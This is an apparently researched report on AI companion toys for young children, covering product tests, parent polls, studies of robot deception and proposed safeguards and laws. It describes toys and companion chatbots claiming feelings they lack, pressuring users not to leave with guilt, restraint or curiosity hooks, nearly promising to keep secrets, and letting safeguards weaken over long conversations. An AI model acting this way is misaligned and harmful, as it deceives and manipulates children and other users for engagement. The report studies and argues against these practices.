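In January 2026, Miko 3 told the tester that the chats made it happy. When she asked whether it liked talking to her as much as she liked talking to it, the robot answered, "Not as much as I like you." When she asked whether it ever wished it could hold her hand, it said that it did, and that holding hands would be a nice way to show friendship. Danaher would class both answers as superficial state deception, since the robot claims a liking and a wish that it doesn't have.

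In each case the tester expressed emotion first, and a language model tends to answer in the tone it is addressed in. The tests are still relevant because children also speak to toys this way: the children in the Cambridge study told Gabbo, without any prompting, that they loved it. However, the tester also confessed to a crush, and a 5-year-old is less likely to do that.

Earlier in the conversation about the crush, the tester asked, "Can we talk all night?" and Miko 3 replied, "Of course." This answer makes no claim about feelings, so a rule against such claims would not have prohibited it. A parent might mind it more than the answer about holding hands.

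No toy promises outright to keep a secret in the published exchanges, but Grem came close. When a tester said that she felt she could trust it with her thoughts, the toy promised to be there for her all the time. A child could easily take that as a promise to keep her secrets. Grem produces written transcripts for parents, and Curio told KTVU (*Experts warn against AI toys for kids*) that it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks. Parents and Curio can therefore read what a child confides in Grem.

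A promise of constant availability can also be false because of usage limits, regardless of whether the robot has a mind. Common Sense Media found that some toys that present themselves as always there for the child limit free use to 30 hours a month. A child who talks to such a toy for an hour and a half a day will reach the limit after 20 days, and the toy will then stop talking to her until the next month unless her parents pay.

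According to ConsumerAffairs, the testers in November 2026 concluded that the toys could interact in ways that undermine children's relationships with family and friends. That description would cover both a toy that says "You can always tell me instead" and one that claims to be a better friend than the girl next door. Only the second would be a reason to stop selling the toy, because the first is a fairly ordinary thing for a cheerful toy to say.

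PIRG's 2025 report describes toys that "act dismayed when you say you have to leave" (quoted in The Independent's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*). It also lists the toys' personalities among the new tactics that can keep children engaged for longer (reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). The four toys in that round of testing were for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

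### Toys that deny feelings and act hurt anyway

The tests include no clear example of a toy that tells a child it has no feelings and then sighs when she leaves. This would be the hardest case for a parent to judge, because the company could point to the denial. In the conversations with Miko 3 that Common Sense Media published, nobody asks the robot whether it is alive or has feelings. PIRG's tester did ask Miko 3 how it would feel about being left, but that question presupposes that it can feel something, and the robot's sad answer matched its behaviour.

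The nearest thing to a mismatch is Gabbo, which avoided declaring love to one child but told another that it was happy.

Testers could look for such contradictions by asking the toy at the start whether it has feelings, playing for a while, announcing that they are leaving, and noting what it says and does. Half an hour later they would ask again, because a safeguard that weakens over time on sexual content may weaken on this too. They would repeat the session many times, since the toy composes a new reply each time. A tester who saw no contradiction in 60 sessions could be fairly confident that one occurs in fewer than one session in 20. Sixty half-hour sessions would take 30 hours per toy, which is a lot of work for a charity but not for a manufacturer.

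### How far to trust the tests

A transcript proves that a toy said something once. That is enough to show a fault if the toy suggested jumping off a roof, but for declarations of love, frequency matters. Suppose a toy answers "I love you" by claiming to love the child one time in 50. A child who says it every night for two months has about a 70 percent chance of hearing the claim at least once, but testers who tried the sentence five times would probably miss it.

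PIRG and Common Sense Media are also campaigning organisations. PIRG has urged retailers to slow sales until proper safeguards exist. Common Sense Media says nobody under 18 should use AI companions, and it released its November results on the day New York's governor signed a ban on AI companion toys. Both groups have a reason to publish their most alarming exchanges and leave out the dull ones.

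The testers have also reported some good results. Common Sense Media noted that many of the toys rejected obvious stereotypes and that Bondu responded properly when a tester made a series of statements about self-harm. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that PIRG found improvements in both Kumma and Miko 3 in 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's acted on the findings by removing listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that Amazon will require approval in advance for the AI toys it sells. Retailers may remove a listing just to avoid bad publicity, so the removals don't confirm the test results.

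Software updates can make any test of a toy out of date. Between the two PIRG reports, Miko 3 stopped discouraging users from leaving, and its maker added a switch that turns the chatbot off. A parent who read only the 2025 report would have the wrong idea of the robot on sale a year later. A toy could also get worse after a good review, because a company can replace its language model overnight while the review stays online.

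The makers have said little about affection. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) quotes a Curio spokesperson saying that the company designs its products around parents' permission and control. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to Klein. Curio gave KTVU a similar answer and described how it handles recordings. These replies address privacy and supervision, which parents do worry about, but parents could have complete control over a toy's data and the toy could still tell their daughter that it wishes it could hold her hand. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, has written safety guidelines for AI toys and favours further study over a pause in sales.

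### Two polls of parents

Common Sense Media paid the polling firm SSRS to survey 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 and under in the first week of December 2025. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* gives a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. Klein reports that 49 percent of the parents had bought an AI toy or were considering it. That includes 15 percent who had bought one and 10 percent who definitely planned to, so about half of the 49 percent were only considering it.

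A second poll, published in November 2026, put the share who had an AI toy or were considering one at about one in four. A fall of that size is much too large to be an accident of sampling. It may still not mean that parents have lost interest, because the two figures seem to count different things:

- The second figure covers parents who were considering a purchase "this holiday season", as ConsumerAffairs puts it. The published accounts of the first poll mention no such limit, so a mother who might buy a toy in two years' time would count only in the first.
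- A press release by Common Sense Media (2026) describes the first poll as being about "AI-enabled toys or devices", which is a wider category.
- Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) describes the 49 percent as parents who had bought or "considered buying" such toys. Read literally, that includes parents who thought about it and decided against it.

All three differences would make the first figure larger. In the first poll, 25 percent of parents had bought an AI toy or definitely planned to. The second poll found the same percentage for ownership and seasonal interest combined, so firm interest may hardly have changed. A real decline is also plausible after a year of alarming headlines. It would be better to compare the share of parents who already own an AI toy, since "considering" means different things to different people.

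In the first poll, 22 percent of parents want an AI toy to be a companion and 56 percent don't, according to the risk assessment. The press release gives a slightly lower figure, "nearly one in five", for parents who want a toy to act as a friend or give emotional comfort. The two documents may draw on different questions or round differently, but in both, a minority of parents want a companion and a majority object. Parents mostly hope for education, and 70 percent say it is very or extremely important that the toy helps their child learn.

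The toys depart furthest from parents' wishes when they claim to be friends. Most parents didn't want a friend for their child, but Bondu told a tester that it was real as her friend. Parents can't always avoid such toys by reading the box. Cross told KERO that some packaging calls a chatbot toy an "interactive talking companion" or an "emotional friend" without making it obvious that the toy uses AI. Those words would at least warn a parent who doesn't want a companion, but a parent looking for a toy that teaches spelling may not expect it to also ask for her child's affection.

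The poll's summaries don't include what parents would like a toy to say about itself. A father who doesn't want the toy to be a friend may still dislike hearing it answer "I love you" with "I can't love anyone." The study by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to expect this, since more parents there preferred the chatbot that said it cared to the one that said AI has no feelings. Their children were adolescents, though, and the second chatbot was also drier. Even so, a parent could easily reject "companionship" as a survey option and then prefer the kinder reply when shown both. The press release also groups friendship with emotional comfort, although a parent could want a toy that soothes a child at bedtime but doesn't claim to be her friend.

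### What parents notice

Only 4 percent of parents whose children use AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and another 33 percent weren't sure. Because Common Sense Media itself found that 27 percent of replies were unsuitable, it concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents report.

The two numbers can't be compared in that way, because one is a share of families and the other is a share of replies, most likely to questions that few children ask. The 4 percent is also a very small group. If the parents whose children use AI toys are roughly the 15 percent who had bought one, there were about 150 of them, and 4 percent is six people. With so few, the true share could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 percent.

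The more useful figure is the 33 percent of these parents who didn't know what the toy had been saying, which is understandable when a child plays with it alone in her room. They would be just as unlikely to know whether it had told her that it missed her. A parent who overheard that might not consider it inappropriate, since soft toys in films often say such things.

### Ten parents on pretend play

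Interviews can show why parents set the limits they do, which a poll can't. For *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten American parents for about an hour each between September 2025 and January 2026. They described to the parents an AI chatbot that joins in a child's pretend play, without specifying its form, and showed them two storyboards of awkward situations.

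Nine of the ten feared that such play could weaken a child's relationships with people, especially if the child became emotionally attached. Eight worried that the AI might take over the role of someone important to the child. One parent wanted children to share their thoughts with their parents and would want to avoid "having the robot be the best friend." Another would stop the play if the child formed a stronger relationship with the technology than with other people, a test that parents could apply at home.

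The same parents also saw uses for AI. Six could imagine it as a play object or play partner, and seven hoped it would take some of the work off them. Some found pretend play exhausting. One mother recalled how much mental energy it took to think like a small child, and others would have liked help inventing the next part of a story. One parent thought a chatbot could help their son practise conversation before meeting other children.

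Oh and colleagues point out that parents found the same features attractive and worrying, such as the AI's ability to play a character and adapt to the child. This is awkward for a designer, because a parent who wants the AI to play a lonely dragon is asking for a machine that says "I'm lonely." The simplest way to respect both wishes is to keep the feelings inside the story, so that the dragon is lonely until the game ends and the toy then says good night without claiming to be sad itself. A 4-year-old might not notice the change of speaker, but a different voice for the dragon might help.

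The parents also disagreed about conflict. One complained that a child would never have a conflict with an AI robot, because the robot would do anything the child said. Another wanted the chatbot to have "healthy disagreements" with children so that they could practise dealing with disagreement. Both would presumably dislike a toy that agrees with everything. A toy can disagree honestly without sounding hurt, for instance by saying that the riddle has another answer or that it's the child's brother's turn.

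Interviews with ten parents can reveal their reasons but not how common those reasons are. Nine of the parents had a graduate or professional degree, seven had household incomes of at least $150,000, and two worked on AI or its ethics. The researchers found them through convenience sampling and personal referrals, and their children could be as old as 15. None of the parents was judging a particular toy. Five were generally negative about the idea, three were inclined to take part in the play, and two wanted to investigate first.

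### How adults judge different robot lies

Parents' objections to a toy that acts as a friend could come from a dislike of false feelings in general or from worry about their own children. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, studied the general attitude. They asked 498 adults to read a short story about a robot and judge what it did. Each of the three stories illustrated one of Danaher's types of deception:

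- A robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease tells her that her husband, who is dead, will be home soon.
- A cleaning robot films a visitor who doesn't know that it has a camera.
- A robot moving furniture in a shop says that it is in pain, and a person then asks someone else to take over.

The adults disapproved most of the secret filming, and most of them thought nothing could justify it. They were most tolerant of the lie to the patient, largely because it spared her grief. The robot's pretense of pain fell in between, and about half of those who read that story said it was unjustifiable. Adults who disapproved of a robot's behavior tended to hold its developers or owners responsible.

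This order fits Danaher's view that a concealed recording is worse than a show of feeling. It gives less support to his view that a show of feeling is usually not deception, since the readers found the robot's complaint of pain somewhat deceptive. The shop robot is the closest comparison to a toy because its complaint changed what a person did, as a toy's show of sadness does when it persuades a child to stay for another game.

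But each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differ in many other ways. The lie about the husband was merciful and the complaint of pain got the robot out of work, so readers may have been judging who benefited. Researchers could test this by reversing the motives. In one story, a hospital robot would tell a frightened boy that it is nervous about the scan too. In another, a toy whose maker earns more from longer play would tell a child that it isn't bedtime yet. If adults forgave the robot's invented nerves and condemned the lie about bedtime, they would be objecting more to exploitation than to false feelings. Toy companies most need to ask parents of young children, who might judge both lies more harshly than other adults do.

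## Safeguards in a robot's behaviour that do not depend on what the child understands

A robot can truthfully tell a child that it has no feelings and still keep her playing past bedtime, or do nothing useful when she says she is frightened. A structural safeguard is a limit built into the robot's behaviour, so it works whether or not the child understands what the robot says. For example, a robot that stops talking after 15 minutes will stop even if the child thinks it is alive.

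### Why honest words may not be enough

The case for structural safeguards rests on four claims about honest statements, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A young child may not understand the statement that a robot has no feelings. This is an inference from interviews in which 4-year-olds thought robots had more feeling than older children did and knew less about programming. The Amsterdam researchers gave their explanations to children aged 8 to 10, most of whom evidently understood them. A preschooler might understand "Toys don't get sad", since it is short and requires no knowledge of machines, but she might also repeat it when asked and still worry about the toy at night.

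A child may believe that a robot has no feelings and still feel just as close to it. This claim has moderate support for children of 8 and 9. Closeness barely changed in the 2020 experiment, although it fell in 2023 when the robot did the explaining. The University of Amsterdam points to children's well-established tendency to bond with non-human things, even when they know those things aren't alive. Feeling close to a toy doesn't in itself harm a child, but it gives the toy's maker some influence over her, and telling her that the toy has no feelings doesn't limit how the maker uses that influence.

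The robot's voice, face or conduct may contradict its words. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the software claims about itself. They raise this as a question for testing. The Chicago tutors offer some evidence against it, since pupils aged 9 and 10 seemed to go more by what the robots said than by their expressive manner. The claim is more plausible for preschoolers, who saw more of a mind in a robot when it behaved in a lifelike way, but that experiment didn't combine the behaviour with a spoken denial.

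The best supported of the four claims is that a language model may say something different next time. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the company's written rules for them. Compliance ranged from 72 percent of the prompts for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts were also simple and everyday, with no tricks, and did not cover long conversations, in which PIRG found that some toys' safeguards weakened.

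Even a much better rate would leave some failures. If a toy breaks its rule against claiming feelings in one of every 100 replies on the subject, a child who brings it up three times a day will hear a false claim about once a month.

Any safeguard that exists only as an instruction to the model has the same weakness. A model told to accept goodbyes calmly will sometimes fail to do so. It is safer to build the limit into ordinary software around the model, such as a timer, a recorded farewell or a memory that holds only a few facts.

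### Accepting a goodbye

The most detailed research on how chatbots respond to goodbyes concerns apps for adults. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

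In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a well-being companion called Flourish, produced no such replies in 200, so its true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. A company can therefore build a companion on a language model without it pressuring users to stay.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

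| Type of reply | What Jessie wrote | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care," with a wish for a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Curiosity hook | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
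| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent, the participant answered politely. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". These adults knew they were talking to an AI, which suggests that knowing what a machine is doesn't stop people from using the manners they use with each other.

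The most effective reply makes no claim about feelings, so a toy could follow a rule against saying it is sad and still say, "Before you go, guess what I found!" In a further study of 1,137 adults, participants recognised this kind of hook as manipulative, but it made them no more inclined than a neutral reply did to give up the app or warn others about it. A toy company therefore can't rely on complaints to discover that its product does this. The hook also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

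Neediness kept adults engaged for the shortest time of the five tactics, and many found it off-putting. Children may respond differently, because a 4-year-old who believes her toy is sad may feel she has to stay and look after it.

The maker would program the toy's software to listen for goodbyes and then take over from the model. The software would play one of a few recorded farewells, with no questions or news in them, and turn off the microphone. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common expressions to find goodbyes in written chats, and a toy's list would also need phrases such as "night-night" and "go to sleep". A list isn't enough, because only 12 to 23 percent of the real conversations they checked contained a goodbye. Many children will just wander off, so the toy should also switch itself off after a minute's silence, without calling after them.

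Testers could repeat the audit on the toy with 200 goodbyes, some after two minutes and some at the end of a long session. They should count any hook, question or show of sadness as a failure. They should also say goodbye in the middle of a pretend game, when a doll is leaving for the shops, to see how often the toy shuts down by mistake. That error is annoying but minor, since the child can switch the toy back on.

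### Secrets

A toy should never ask a child to keep a secret, and it should never promise to keep one of hers. A child who tells a toy that somebody is hurting her may feel she has told someone, although no person has heard it. In the product tests, Grem came close to promising to keep a secret.

OpenAI has a narrower rule for teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects the company's models should handle with extra care. According to CDO Magazine, the rules also prohibit advice that would help teenagers hide such behaviour from their parents. A 15-year-old can usually tell a dangerous secret from an embarrassing one, but a 4-year-old often can't. A toy for a 4-year-old therefore needs a rule that covers all secrets, even if it spoils a surprise birthday present.

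The maker could give the toy a fixed answer to "Can you keep a secret?", such as "No, I'm not for secrets. Tell a grown-up you trust." A filter could also stop the toy from saying "our secret" or "don't tell". Filters miss indirect wording, so testers should say things like "You're the only one I can say this to" to the toy and check what it promises in reply.

The safeguard would probably lower a toy's score on the Amsterdam trust scale, which includes a question about whether the robot can keep a secret, but in this case a lower score would be an improvement.

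### Ending on time

A time limit stops play from crowding out sleep, meals and other children. It may also keep the robot's replies from getting worse. In PIRG's long conversations, the first toy's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, so a 15-minute session would end before then. This works only if the model starts the next session without the previous conversation and the child can't start again at once.

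ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17, shows reminders to take a break, but these work only if the teenager agrees to stop. A parent with a linked account can also set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable whether or not the teenager agrees. Torney and Radesky note from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. A toy's timer should therefore be on by default.

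The timer is the simplest safeguard to build because it works without processing speech, but it is hard to make the toy stop gently. A toy that goes silent halfway through a story may upset a child more than one that runs two minutes over, so the software should choose a story that fits the time left and tell the child that it is the last one. Testers can ask for a long story just before the limit, beg for another, and check that the toy still stops.

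### Leaving feelings for the child to raise

As a safeguard, the toy answers questions about feelings and responds when a child mentions her own, but doesn't raise the subject first. A toy that greets a child with "I missed you!" makes a false claim before she has asked anything. Opening with "Tell me what's making you sad" makes no claim, but it invites her to confide in a machine when she may only have wanted a riddle.

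OpenAI's rules for teenagers restrict what ChatGPT can claim about having feelings more than whether it can discuss the subject. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out romantic talk, anything that encourages a teenager to depend on the chatbot emotionally, and any hint that it is conscious or has feelings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, Lauren Jonas, who heads the company's work on young people and families, added that the chatbot shouldn't call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had identified "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the chatbot. The word "hypothetical" suggests that the team based its list at least partly on reasoning about what might happen.

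A rule that a toy must not imply it has feelings is less demanding for a company than a rule that it must deny having them. OpenAI can forbid its chatbot to say that it missed someone while leaving the question of machine consciousness open, and a toy maker could do the same.

The rules are a limited model for toys because they are written for teenagers and describe only how OpenAI intends its software to behave. Torney and Radesky had not yet tested the new version when they wrote, and OpenAI has not published how accurately it identifies users under 18. OpenAI has also released teen-safety policies for other developers to use in their products, but policies written for teenagers will need rewriting for young children's toys.

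A toy's maker could script the greeting and the first few play suggestions, and keep the model from sending anything while the child is silent. A tester could then talk only about trains for 15 minutes and count how often the toy brings up its own feelings or the child's.

A robot that teaches children to manage emotions can't follow this rule strictly, because its lessons are about feelings. The Chicago tutors asked pupils about their own experiences in planned lessons with a researcher nearby. A school could reasonably allow an exception under those conditions.

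### Remembering less

If a toy stores what a child says about her fears and family quarrels, it can bring this up at the wrong moment or repeat it in front of a visitor, and a data breach can expose it. Memory also makes a toy seem emotionally closer to the child than it is. If it later asks whether Daddy has come home, she may reasonably conclude that it was worrying about her.

The maker's best approach is to list what the toy may keep and delete everything else when the session ends. The list might include the child's first name, her favourite game, and the page where a story stopped. Deleting only what the software identifies as private is less reliable, because it could miss a remark like "we live at Grandma's now". To check the deletion, a tester can tell the toy on Monday that her parents are fighting, ask about it on Tuesday, and inspect the stored file, including any copy on the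 company's servers.

This safeguard has a drawback. The Chicago tutor may have appealed to pupils partly because it remembered what each of them said, and a hospital robot could comfort a child by recalling her football team. A football team can go on the list, but a child who wants to continue yesterday's conversation about her grandmother's illness will find that the toy has no record of it. The toy should say so plainly instead of guessing.

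### Passing distress to an adult

When a 3-year-old told the toy Gabbo he was sad, it answered cheerfully. A toy should instead stop the game, acknowledge what the child said and send them to a grown-up. It could also alert the adult itself, with a chime or a message to a parent's phone.

OpenAI already sends such alerts for teenagers in a limited set of high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. According to Jonas, employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. An hour is far too long for a frightened 4-year-old, but the adult she needs is usually nearby. Human review would also mean that strangers read what small children say in their bedrooms.

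Without review, false alarms become a problem. Suppose a child is seriously distressed in 20 of every 10,000 sessions. A detector that catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly reacts to 2 percent of ordinary sessions would send 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. Only one alert in 12 would be real, and many parents would start to ignore the alerts. The toy should therefore readily send children to a grown-up, since an unnecessary trip does little harm, and save phone messages for clear cases.

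Missed cases are worse than false alarms. Torney and Radesky ask how often OpenAI's system fails to send an alert it should have sent, and warn that unreliable alerts can give parents a false sense of safety. A maker could measure its toy's failure rate with recordings of young children's speech, including mumbling and crying, because software that confuses "I'm sad" with "you're sad" will miss many cases. No alert to a parent can handle the case where the child is afraid of that parent. A message describing what the child said could put her in danger, so the toy should suggest more than one adult to talk to and the message should give few details.

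### Sending the child back to other people

A toy can direct a child's attention towards her family and friends, or towards itself. Parents have said in polls and interviews that they worry about a toy taking a person's place. One of OpenAI's four commitments to teenagers is to encourage offline relationships and other trusted support.

Encouraging a small child to turn to other people works better as a game than as advice. A toy can ask her to find out her brother's favourite animal, or offer a riddle that takes two players. The maker would write these activities in advance and put one near the end of each session. Testers would have to watch families at home to see whether the child actually goes to someone else. Counting how often the toy mentions other people is a poor test, because the child may ignore its suggestions.

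A robot's suggestion that a child spend time with other people can hurt if nobody is available. A child who has just moved to a new town may hear "Go and play with your friends" as a reminder that she has none. "Show someone your drawing" is safer, because she can show it to a parent, a neighbour or, the next day, a teacher.

### Planning for the product's end

When Moxie's maker announced that the robots would stop working, parents had little time to prepare their children. For *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the shutdown and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. They used the answers to develop a framework that divides the duties among five parties.

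| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Company | Keep its finances sound, plan for closure, and warn parents before purchase that a child may become attached |
| Developers | Make basic functions work without the company's servers, and release a final software update |
| Marketers | Stop advertising the robot as a companion that will always be there |
| Parents | Limit use, explain that the robot isn't alive, arrange time with other children, and help with the loss |
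| Government | Oversee the industry and perhaps guarantee some continued service |

Participants named the company most often. They were almost evenly divided on whether a service like Moxie's should have to continue after its maker fails. Supporters suggested families could pay $10 a month or run the software themselves. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and some thought ending an unhealthy attachment would be good for the child. One participant was appalled that anyone had programmed the robot "to more or less simulate death".

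Yang and colleagues propose building a robot in layers, so that it has all its functions when connected to the internet, fewer on the home network alone, and basic conversation and play with no connection. Before selling the robot, the company would set aside money through insurance or an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until it is needed. A maker can test the layered design by disconnecting a finished toy from its servers and giving it to someone who doesn't know it is disconnected. The design works if the toy can still tell a stored story and say goodbye.

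The framework reflects what adults consider fair after watching children cry, and the survey included none of the affected families. The framework therefore can't show which measures would reduce a child's grief. A robot that is suddenly limited to ten sentences might even upset a child more than a robot that stops working.

Two of the proposals also conflict with limiting a toy's memory. Yang and colleagues want stored memories to survive a shutdown and a dashboard to show parents how often a child uses the robot and how affectionately she talks to it. A toy can easily record minutes of use without listening to anyone, but to measure affection it has to analyse everything the child says. That is very intrusive, given that her parents could learn the same thing by asking her.

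### Which safeguards researchers have tried with children

The main evidence for these safeguards comes from older people. De Freitas and colleagues studied adults, OpenAI wrote its rules for teenagers, and Yang and colleagues surveyed adults about other people's children. The Amsterdam transparency experiments and the Chicago study varied what an adult or the robot itself told children about the robot, but they did not compare ways of ending a session or handling a secret. Companies may have run unpublished trials, and smaller studies may exist.

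Researchers have observed children when some of these protections were missing or failed. The children in Washington struggled to make Curio's toys stop talking, Gabbo mishandled a child's sadness in the Cambridge recordings, and parents filmed their children's reactions to the news about Moxie. These cases strongly support easy exits, a better response to distress and a plan for closure, but they don't show how well any particular design would work. For secrecy, memory limits and turning a child towards other people, the argument relies mostly on general knowledge of children and on what toys have said to adult testers.

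An experiment on goodbyes would be fairly easy to run with 4-year-olds. After ten minutes of play, a parent would call the child to have a snack. The toy would say a plain goodbye to half the children and nothing to the rest. Researchers would time how long each child took to leave and note whether she looked back or seemed worried. They wouldn't need a group that hears the toy plead, and including one would be hard to justify at that age.

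### A four-year-old's question

Suppose a 4-year-old is putting on her shoes to go out with her father. She turns to her toy rabbit and says, "I love you. Are you sad when I go?"

The rabbit could answer, "Yes, I'm so sad when you go! Can we play one more game?" The claim to be sad is false, and it gives her a reason to stay that she can't check. If she leaves anyway, she may think she has hurt the rabbit. A cheerful goodbye afterwards wouldn't fully repair this, because she would still believe that it was sad.

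A flat denial would be "No. I am a machine and I do not have feelings." This doesn't discourage her from leaving, but it ignores the affectionate half of what she said, and "machine" may mean little to her. It also leaves her in the hall with nothing to do next. If she asks "Why not?", the conversation starts again just as she is leaving.

A better reply is "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a toy, so I don't get sad. Bye-bye! Go and tell Daddy about our dragon." The rabbit then turns itself off. The reply is short and true, and it welcomes her remark without claiming to feel the same. The goodbye contains no question, and the last sentence gives her something to share with her father, who can love her back.

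These safeguards reduce the harm from the four weaknesses of honest words. A child who doesn't understand why a toy can't be sad can still leave. If she understands but loves the rabbit as much as before, the rabbit doesn't use that love to keep her from leaving. Its voice could still contradict its words, so the maker should record the farewell in an even tone, without a sigh or drooping ears. If the model wrongly makes the rabbit say it will be sad, the rabbit will still play the recorded goodbye and shut down, provided that separate software controls both.

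The main weakness is that the software may misjudge whether she is leaving. She might ask the same question in the middle of a game, and a rabbit that says "Bye-bye!" and switches off would seem to be sending her away for saying that she loves it. The software could save the full farewell for when she has clearly said she is going or the session is nearly over. At other times the rabbit would give the true answer and carry on with the dragon. The rabbit's last line is also wrong if the father isn't there, so a phrase such as "Tell someone about our dragon" would be more dependable.

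### Objections to the limits

Most of these limits apply to only a few moments in a session and leave the jokes, stories and games alone, so they need not make a robot cold or leave it with little to offer. Flourish, for example, passed the goodbye audit while presenting itself as a supportive companion. The memory limit and the rule against raising feelings restrict the robot more, especially if it is supposed to help a child over several months. Schools and hospitals, where trained adults supervise the robot, could relax those two and keep the rest, but a company selling a toy for a child's bedroom can't count on an adult being nearby.

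The objection that the limits take comfort away from lonely children is harder to answer. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. If that is also true of children, a 15-minute limit takes comfort from a child who has nobody else to talk to that afternoon. Accepting her goodbye does not take away similar comfort, since the adults who stayed longer after manipulative replies were not staying for enjoyment. A designer could therefore let parents lengthen the sessions for a child who benefits from them, while keeping the rules on goodbyes, secrets and distress for every child. Those rules matter particularly for lonely children, because those who would miss a toy most may also be the easiest to keep from leaving.

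Toys with these safeguards still need to be honest, because the safeguards only control how a toy behaves while it is switched on. Some makers might use them as an excuse to drop honesty, arguing that a toy that always lets children leave and never keeps them up late does no harm by saying that it loves them. But a child who has heard that her toy rabbit is sad without her can leave on time, with a calm goodbye, and still spend the morning at nursery worrying that it is lonely.

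## Laws that require disclosure and laws that ban companion toys

Legislators who object to toys that act like friends can require the toys to tell children what they are, or can ban them. California and New York have done both. The notices they require tell users that a chatbot isn't human, but few children think a toy rabbit is human. The bans depend mainly on how a toy behaves, so they may cover a bear that truthfully denies having feelings but not a doll that says "I love you". In October 2026 New York added another kind of law, which prohibits chatbots from claiming to have feelings when they talk to minors.

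### Notices that a chatbot is not human

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that run companion chatbots. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, 2026). The definition has no exception for toys, so it probably covers an AI toy that remembers a child from one day to the next.

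The company must give a clear notice if its chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, which hardly any toy would do. But the company has further duties to users it knows are minors, and the maker of a toy for 4-year-olds could hardly deny knowing that its users are minors. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, the company must tell these users that they are interacting with AI. In a long conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

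Three hours is a very long time for a young child to play with one toy, so few children would ever hear the reminder.

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will replace SB 243's rules for known minors with a longer set called Adam's Law, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. By default, a child's chatbot will keep no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions from age 16, and will send no push notifications. It will allow one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The company must still tell children periodically that they are talking to AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date, with independent audits from 2029. Most of these rules are structural safeguards,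 but some toys' own safeguards failed in less than an hour in PIRG's tests, so they could fail within the continuous use the law allows.

Since 5 November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to tell users they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues. They can give it "either verbally or in writing". Most 4-year-olds can't read, so a written notice would at best reach their parents.

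An earlier bill came close to requiring the sentence "I have no feelings". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), introduced that March, would have made every companion state that it is a computer program and "is unable to feel human emotion". The notice that became law has no such sentence. The bill's wording would at least have addressed what a young child may believe, but "human emotion", like "feelings like yours", does not rule out a robot kind of sadness.

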